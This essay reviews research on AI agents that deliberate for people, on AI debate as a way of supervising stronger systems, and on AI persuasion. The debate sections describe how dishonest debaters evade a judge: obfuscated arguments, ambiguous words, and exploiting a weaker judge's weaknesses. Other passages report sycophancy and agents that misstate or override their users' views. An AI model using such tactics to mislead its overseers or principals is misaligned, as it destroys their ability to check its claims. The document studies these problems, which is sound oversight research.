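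Lazar and Manuali add that people can't develop civic virtue by having software practise politics for them. The losers in a dispute also need a reason to accept the result. Unlike a majority vote, which anyone can follow, a language model turns many opinions into one in a way nobody can fully inspect. Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents would be as varied in their thinking as the people they represent, or would come up with new proposals as political visionaries do. They think these values matter much more when a decision involves the coercive power of the state than when a group chooses how a chatbot should talk.

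*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the related objection that language models have no moral responsibility for what they produce, so nobody can meaningfully hold them to account. If a committee asks a resident why the heritage of the site matters, the resident has to give a reason and stand by it. An agent can give a reason, but it loses nothing if the reason is bad. The resident could take responsibility for what the agent says, much as clients do with their lawyers, but only if the resident knows what it has said.

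An AI proxy gives a say to a resident who would otherwise have missed the meeting, and that resident gives up very little. A resident who would have attended loses the exchange with neighbours, and easy delegation may tempt such residents to stay at home. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) therefore want AI to make it easier for people to take part, without substituting its judgement for theirs. In Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs warns that discussions held entirely between digital twins could deprive people of their agency and of the social ties that dialogue strengthens.

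### How Habermolt works

On Habermolt, a public platform that Low and colleagues built, users delegate deliberation to AI agents. A new user chats with an agent, which asks about their values and saves what it learns as a free-text memory. The agent uses this memory in every deliberation it joins. Users can also connect an agent they run themselves.

When a user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the topic. The agent can also look through the open deliberations on its own at intervals the user sets, join those where it judges its memory sufficient, and write an opinion without consulting the user. Its instructions are to state the user's position in the first sentence, avoid hedging, and say so if its memory contains no clear position.

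The platform then looks for a statement that the whole group can support. Any agent can read all the opinions and propose a candidate. Every agent ranks the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. If one statement beats each of the others head to head, it wins. Sometimes no statement does, as in this invented example with nine agents:

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
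|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Approve with a noise limit | Wait for the grid connection | Refuse |
| 3 | Wait for the grid connection | Refuse | Approve with a noise limit |
| 2 | Refuse | Approve with a noise limit | Wait for the grid connection |

The noise limit beats waiting by 6 votes to 3, waiting beats refusal by 7 to 2, and refusal beats the noise limit by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from the noise limit through waiting to refusal has wins of 6 and 7 votes, so its strength is 6. Refusal's direct win over the noise limit has a strength of only 5, so the noise limit ranks above refusal. The noise limit's direct win over waiting has a strength of 6, and the chain from waiting back through refusal has a strength of 5, so the noise limit also ranks above waiting and wins overall.

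Deliberations have no fixed end. If an agent later proposes a fourth statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can then move it up or down. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. Each week, a language model picks the recent action by their agent that is most likely to have misrepresented them, and the platform emails it to them for review.

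### Opinions that sound alike

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions. To see whether the agents were expressing individual views, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts. Higher scores, up to 1, mean the texts are more alike.

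| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent hosted outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues counted all but one of the agents as having a substantial memory, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or two or three sentences. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15.

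The probable explanation is that an agent whose memory contains little about a topic gives its model's default opinion. The agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, and their opinions were just as similar, so the pattern doesn't seem limited to one supplier's models.

The benefit of the interviews is less certain, because the 0.649 figure is based on 33 opinions. Users chose whether to be interviewed, so those who were may have had more distinctive views or picked more divisive topics. Similarity is also an imperfect sign of misrepresentation. Users may actually have agreed with each other, and an agent could write something original that its user would reject.

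### From many opinions to one statement

Low and colleagues then compared Habermolt's way of choosing a statement with nine alternatives, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models acted as judges. To measure how representative a statement was, the judges used each agent's profile and opinion to decide whether the statement suited that agent better than a baseline, which a single model had written after reading all the opinions. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for text that reads like legislation.

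| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Actionability out of 5 (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's candidates and Schulze ranking | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because a statement that stays close to what everyone shares tends to become generic, while one that names an institution and a deadline will lose some supporters. But the judges differed widely on how well the specific statement suited agents. The GPT judge usually rated it a worse fit than the baseline, and the Claude judge usually rated it a better one.

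The judges agreed that Habermolt's winners were vague. The scoring guide's example of a statement rated 2 is "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which would give a planning committee very little to act on. No user rated the statements for this comparison. The judges relied on what the agents had written about their users, so a statement could score well by matching an agent's mistake.

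Habermolt's agents vote on statements they have written themselves. The methods that separated writing from voting all produced less representative statements, and the best of them was only slightly more actionable, so the worry that agents voting on their own statements would write whatever will win did not hold up.

### Few users correct their agents

If an agent misrepresents its user, the user is supposed to correct it. Of the 91 users who had submitted opinions through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or they may never have checked it.

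Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong with a draft. Roughly half of the complaints followed an email that drew attention to risky-looking opinions, so the exchanges aren't typical of what users do unprompted. Some users toned down claims that went too far, for example by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". The instruction not to hedge may have encouraged such overstatement. Others added a consideration that the agent had left out. One complained, "I don't even know what this is saying", and asked for simpler language. Another objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent's new draft conceded the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

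Correcting an agent usually changes its memory and so its future opinions, but not the opinions it has already given in similar deliberations. The user has to find and fix those one at a time, and a more active agent will have given more of them. Delegation saves people time because they don't have to take part themselves, but they can take responsibility for what their agent said only if they go back and read it.

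The platform also can't distinguish between users who edit an opinion to correct the agent and users who have changed their minds. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which is the case. Without that information, they cannot show whether Habermolt changes the views of the people it represents. Lazar and Manuali expect a proxy to prevent such changes.

### Whether the agent reaches the outcome its principal would have reached

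Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a test that doesn't depend on users noticing mistakes. They call it digital representation. Suppose an agent takes a person's place in a group decision. It represents that person well if the group's decision is, on average, worth as much to the participants as it would have been with the person there. The shortfall is:

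gap = the largest difference between (expected value of the outcome with the person) and (expected value of the outcome with the agent)

The comparison covers every decision procedure and every way of valuing outcomes that the designer wants the agent to handle. A perfect representative has a gap of zero. It can use different wording from the person's, because two objections that differ only in style can have the same effect. But closely imitating individual remarks isn't enough, since small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

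Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of British volunteers discussing political questions in groups of three to five. Each volunteer wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the volunteers criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained agents to write the criticisms, using records from 1,828 people, and tested them on 462 others. When the trained agents replaced one or all members of a group, the revised statement was about as valuable to the volunteers as the one based on their own criticisms. Untrained agents did noticeably worse.

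These agents had an easier job than Habermolt's autonomous agents, because each could read its principal's opinion on the question. Also, another model estimated the value of each statement, rather than the volunteers judging it themselves.

An agent can also pass an outcome test without representing anybody well. The mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so when an agent replaced only one person, it often made little difference what the agent wrote. One volunteer warned that too severe a wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country, but the smaller of the trained agents replied on the volunteer's behalf that it agreed with the draft, which it said captured "the nuances of the issue well". If 3,000 residents object to a data centre and an agent garbles one objection, the decision won't change, but that resident would still have good reason to complain. Norms for AI advocates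 could address this by requiring them to stay within their principal's views.

Jarrett and colleagues built their agents to simulate decisions, for example to test a procedure before using it with real people. They do not recommend the agents as substitutes for human accountability.

### How people rate being represented

Anthis and colleagues asked 746 Americans to compare taking part in a deliberation with being represented in one, after they had tried both. Participants helped divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety through three processes. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

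Participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 out of ten on average, having an agent speak 6.9 and the single model 6.1. They rated the first two about equally fair. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues also asked how agents would compare with a discussion among people, which nobody in the study had tried, and participants were evenly split.

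Being represented also seemed to change people's views. Participants moved an average of 13.9% of the budget between priorities after an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4% after they spoke for themselves. The philosophical objection might lead one to expect a larger difference. But the interview could account for some of the movement, and people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The comparison also leaves out the experience Lazar and Manuali value most, since even the participants who spoke for themselves were talking to software.

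In a separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues ran almost 6,000 discussions to find out what gave an agent influence. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write at greater length or be less cooperative. Stating preferences as numbers and speaking later also helped. Agents using Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those using the other four models, while agents using Mistral Large had less. Confident and articulate people already dominate public meetings. Agents could reduce that advantage, but they would give a new one to people who know how to instruct them or can pay for a better one. Among participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

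### Whether AI changes minds the way deliberation does

An agent that states its principal's opening position correctly may still respond to the discussion differently than the principal would. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a small test of this, with 60 discussions on three topics. Flechtner used survey answers to group members of real citizens' assemblies by the considerations they thought important, and gave each agent a profile based on one group. In the human assemblies, members came to agree more about the considerations, and their agreement about what to do grew even more. The agents also came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy preferences hardly converged.

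Flechtner criticizes Habermolt, among other projects, for wrongly assuming that agents reason as citizens would. The criticism applies to the opinions Habermolt's agents generate autonomously, but the agents don't debate each other, and users can at least overrule them.

Conversations with AI might still change people's own views in the way deliberation does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests this against Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again to see how their opinions have changed.

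Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects including taxes, climate policy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people and assigned each one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had no instructions to take a side.

The proposals that gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The travel conversations produced no such pattern, so chatbot use alone doesn't explain it. The six models influenced people in very similar ways, which suggests that switching providers may not change how a user is influenced.

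However, the AI conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged, whereas the Deliberative Polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents would, though they did not test this. The absence of opponents may be enough to explain the difference, since participants in a Deliberative Poll meet people from the other party, while each participant in this experiment talked only to a machine.

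The match with the polls shows only that opinions tended to move in the same direction, possibly for different reasons. Deliberative Polls are also not a neutral standard, because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues add that an AI could sometimes inform people better than a poll did, and advise developers against training models to match the polls' results.

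## Whether hearing both AI advocates makes people more accurate

A chatbot that discusses politics with one person has no opponent to correct it. Researchers have tested the effect of adding an opponent mainly through AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Most of them were studying how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly, not public deliberation. But the judge is in much the same position as a councillor listening to two experts who know more than she does. The experiments use questions with a right answer, so researchers can measure the judge's accuracy.

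### How the debate game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out rules for a debate between two AI systems. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

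In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The systems follow a single line of objection and reply until they reach a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything there is to say about the two places. Irving and colleagues argue that if both sides argue as well as possible, this one line is good evidence of how the whole debate would end.

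In theory, a judge can settle very large questions this way. Suppose two advocates both hold a noise log with 8,760 hourly readings, and the first understates how many hours were over the limit. The second asks for separate totals for each half of the year. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half-year totals must be false too, or they won't add up. The second advocate picks out a false one and asks for totals for each half of that period. After at most 14 halvings, they are arguing about a single hour, which a committee can look up. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting primes. In computer science terms, a judge who can only check proposed answers can handle the class of problems called NP, while one who watches a perfectly played debate can handle PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however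 long it takes.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. Their first test used images rather than language. Two programs were assigned competing answers about which handwritten digit a picture showed, and they revealed a few of its pixels to an image classifier that received no other input. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The pixels were genuine, which matters for the same reason that verifiable evidence matters in the economic models of competing advocates. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about how a coin landed isn't useful if the judge can't see the coin.

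### Arguments too tangled to refute

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that when people played the game, mostly on physics problems with surprising answers, dishonest debaters avoided questions, exploited ambiguous words, and combined true statements in misleading ways. The researchers changed the rules to stop each tactic. For example, because AI systems can be copied, one rule lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that was saved earlier and hasn't seen the debate since. If the opponent has quietly changed the meaning of a word, its answers will contradict the copy's.

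Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument from many plausible steps, a few of which are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which steps are false. In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. Repeating this many times produces a collection of reasonable-sounding false claims from which almost anything follows.

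Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. A judge with time to check five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in a sound argument. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest experts sometimes need them and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. The noise log was easier to check because the opponent could tell at every stage which half was false. With a traffic forecast that combines hundreds of assumptions, the opponent may not be able to tell which part is wrong.

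The 2018 proposal assumed that an honest debater could carry out an impossibly large number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions that an honest debater can win in a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses far more. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, explains that debates which split a problem into parts were still open to obfuscated arguments, because a dishonest debater could, with little effort, create work that its honest opponent could not finish. Researchers proposed another protocol in 2025 to reduce this problem. These are mathematical results about idealised judges, and they don't show how well a tired committee would judge a debate.

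*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate demands too much of judges. In its approach, the AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. Rival campaigns would need a reason to cooperate, since the side with the weaker case may benefit from confusion.

### Early experiments and what the judge didn't know

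Between 2022 and 2024, results depended largely on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let debaters quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, and let the judge ask questions. Debate then beat consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work, including two studies from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI debaters also helped weaker judges when the text was hidden, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without hidden information, debate did not reliably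 beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the early experiments may therefore have come from quotations that gave judges facts they couldn't otherwise see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

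Those experiments largely ignored the opinions people usually bring to a public dispute. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles.

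The judges first gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a single side, which was correct about half the time. The judges could question the AI systems, which could cite sources. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
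|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that it misled judges less often. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. A lone consultant arguing for a falsehood persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right answer. Consultants arguing for the truth persuaded about three-quarters of the judges who had started with the wrong one. But more judges had started with the right answer, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

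The sceptics improved by seven points after debate, as much as the mainstream judges did. But they also improved after consultancy, and the difference between the two formats was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that a second advocate helps therefore comes mainly from judges who already accepted the scientific consensus.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result. Lower is better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate, where they heard both sides (0.231), and worse after consultancy, where they heard only one (0.335).

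### Science that few people know

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments with 507 human judges on subjects where most people's opinions are weak. They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and "mirror" molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research in that decade and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the false statement more plausible.

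The researchers first asked people about the general subject and arranged for roughly half of each group to hold a false belief about it. Participants then chose between two specific statements. They either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, and then chose again.

Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question, 38 (41.3%) had the right answer beforehand and 53 (57.6%) had it afterwards. The debate corrected 19 people and misled four. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, the AI corrected 16 and misled 18, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group.

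Coin-tossing would be right half the time on average, and could produce 53 right answers out of 92. The improvement over people's first answers is much less likely to be luck. Carro and colleagues had other participants read debates before a group discussion. When the two groups were combined, 61.3% of participants were right after reading, which is clearly better than chance.

People who began with a false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44% accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right. A public that starts out misinformed could learn a good deal from a debate and still vote for the wrong answer.

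Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than it had been in the COVID-19 experiment. Readers who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. The evidence that people could apply what they had learned was weaker. When the final question was about a different aspect of the same subject, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase could be due to chance.

### Votes, discussions and panels of machines

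Committees usually decide by vote, so Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate small groups would have been. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. Under simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the human experiments.

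Much of the groups' advantage over single judges comes from combining votes. Three independent people who are each right 57.6% of the time will produce a correct majority about 61% of the time. If members are usually wrong, combining their votes makes the result less accurate. When most members started with a false general belief, the confidence-weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time.

Discussion among participants did not measurably improve their accuracy. In groups with a neutral coordinator, 63.0% of participants were right after reading the debate and 62.2% were right after discussing it for three to ten minutes. On these factual questions, the benefit came from reading both sides, though public deliberation has other purposes.

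AI judges benefited less from debate. When they were not told to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little to gain because they already had most of the facts. The smaller ones may have been unable to evaluate the arguments. A council therefore could not assume that giving its AI system both sides' submissions would make the system's assessment more accurate.

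Several copies of the same model may not be more reliable than one. Carro and colleagues formed panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, instructed some to hold the true general belief and others the false one, and had them discuss each debate. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The lone judges with the right answer had been more confident than those with the wrong one. Requiring a consensus reduced the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

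Panels that mixed models and personas showed the opposite pattern. It was clearest in seven-member panels, where outnumbered judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so they can't say which made the difference. The judges in the uniform panels may also have followed their instructions too faithfully. Even so, the uniform panels' results are a reason not to treat agreement among several identical AI systems as independent confirmation.

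### What would change outside the experiments

The debates that people read in Carro and colleagues' experiments were much easier to follow than a public dispute. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate was at most 600 words, shorter than many objections to planning applications. Both advocates ran on the same model and argued over two statements, one of which was true. In a real dispute, both sides may be wrong, or neither may mention the most important fact.

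The researchers also paid people to read to the end and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, although they dropped some of the others only to keep the groups balanced. The results may not apply to elections, where people who skim also vote.

The starting scores are unusual too, because the researchers chose to include many people with false beliefs and wrote false statements that would appeal to them. The 16-point gain is therefore not an estimate of how much debate would improve the general public's accuracy. Debate can't improve the accuracy of people who already know the answer, and it might have less effect in a population with stronger convictions.

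Enough people also have to hear both sides to offset the harm done by hearing only one. In a public like Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, people who read a debate would gain 6.9 points of accuracy, while people who heard from one advocate, who is wrong about half the time, would lose 7.5. If everyone did one or the other, more than 52% would have to read the debate for average accuracy to rise. A public of people like the sceptics, who improved under both formats, would have no such threshold.

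Rival texting agents fall between these cases because the voter hears both sides but no rebuttals, a setup researchers call double consultancy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found double consultancy to be the strongest of several alternatives to debate they tested. It might preserve some of the benefit of competition if both campaigns reach the same voter and the voter replies to both.

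Recchia and colleagues ran a related experiment with 192 people, using questions that an AI system answered correctly about 75% of the time. Participants knew the AI was usually right, and half of them read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the AI's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Consultancy is a fair stand-in for a campaign's agent, which argues for its principal whatever the facts, but a poor one for an ordinary chatbot that tries to answer correctly. A voter with a reliable neutral source might do better to consult it than to judge a debate.

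More capable advocates could change the results in either direction. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of several oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less often as the system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues report that when one group of researchers trained AI debaters to argue before a weaker AI judge, answers to mathematical problems became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

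### Policy questions with advocates on both sides

Few experiments have exposed the same person to persuasive AI advocates from both sides of a policy question. Persuasion experiments usually give each person one advocate. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the chatbots argued only in favour of immigration or only against the minimum wage. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise paired each participant with a single persuader, human or AI, on one of ten British policy issues.

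Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans each talked for about six minutes to a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. Chatbots that agreed with a voter had little effect. If these effects added up, a voter who talked to both chatbots would move slightly towards the candidate they opposed. But each chatbot might give the voter answers to the other's arguments, and then neither would have much effect. No participant talked to both chatbots, so the experiment can't show which would happen.

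A few studies come closer. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion of a social issue. The chatbot opposed their views, supported them, or presented both sides. The opposing chatbot changed people's opinions the most, although they trusted it less. The balanced chatbot, however, was a single adviser with no rival to rebut it. Carro and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment by Li Shi and colleagues in which several AI personas debated controversial issues. Reading the debate did not shift people's beliefs more than conventional search results did, but it offered some protection to people especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

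The gap exists partly because, as Carro and colleagues explain, a change of opinion on such a question would not show that anyone's judgement had improved. Hewitt and colleagues compared opinion changes with those in Deliberative Polls as a substitute, but their participants also had only one AI partner. An experiment with two rival advocates could measure whether people got the underlying facts right or could afterwards explain the other side's case.

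### Advocates in cases that divided the courts

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied competing advocates in cases without an agreed answer. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges decided the cases. Some of these judges were the same model with different settings.

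Suttle and Lillis wanted to know whether a verdict depended on the case or on who argued it. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. For any two advocates, they measured a judge's persuadability as:

persuadability = (difference between the advocates' numbers of wins) ÷ (2 × number of trials)

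If one advocate wins 75 out of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. These figures do not prove that the verdicts were unfair, because a good judge should respond to a good argument. But they mean that if an AI system assessed a planning dispute, the side with the better model could have a considerable advantage even on the same facts.

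Some of the influence came from the substance of the arguments. When an advocate received a summary of the arguments real lawyers had made in the case, it won more often against a copy of itself without the summary. This happened in all eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small.

Factors unrelated to the law also influenced the judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The rate was highest for GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which had seemed to be among the hardest judges to persuade. When Suttle and Lillis showed it an argument for only the side it had originally rejected, it changed its decision 82% of the time. Its decisions after hearing both sides were probably closer to guessing than to independent judgment.

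A second advocate gave some protection against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it read a one-sided argument for the opposite result, but in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy and argue that having two opposed parties largely removes the problem because there is no single user to agree with.

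Two law graduates also picked the argument more likely to persuade a judge in each of 180 pairs. They agreed on 100 pairs, where about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, and neither graduate ranked it last. An official who relied on an AI assessment of two submissions could therefore favour one for qualities that a trained lawyer would not consider strengths.

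## Whether audiences can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones

Suttle and Lillis asked their law graduates which argument was more likely to persuade a judge, not which was more accurate. In a public dispute accuracy matters more, and people usually have to judge it without an expert's help. The hope that rival advocates will bring out the truth depends on true claims being somewhat easier to argue for than false ones, though not on every listener checking every claim. The truth advantage is researchers' term for how much more persuasive advocates are when they argue for a true claim than for a false one. Researchers have found it in some experiments but not in others.

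### Why AI out-persuaded expert debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was human. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and measured every effect against a chat about a non-political subject.

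The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some had long experience. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

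| Human persuaders | Change in attitudes they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters again, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see how it would have responded at any point in their earlier conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI, and their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

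The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and the two then did equally well. Before that, the AI had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds.

The slower AI also made far fewer fact-checkable claims per conversation, about 12, down from about 37. This measure, called claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. It was also linked to persuasiveness among the human persuaders alone, and it predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

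Thirteen groups is a small sample, and slowing an AI down changes more than its claim density. A comparison with coached debaters also suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to about four and a half. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

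Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility is the most worrying for public deliberation, because an AI advocate can produce a long list for almost any position.

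Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that texts people shortly before a vote would lose little of its effect, but a council that consults for a year might find that most of the persuasion had worn off by the time it decided.

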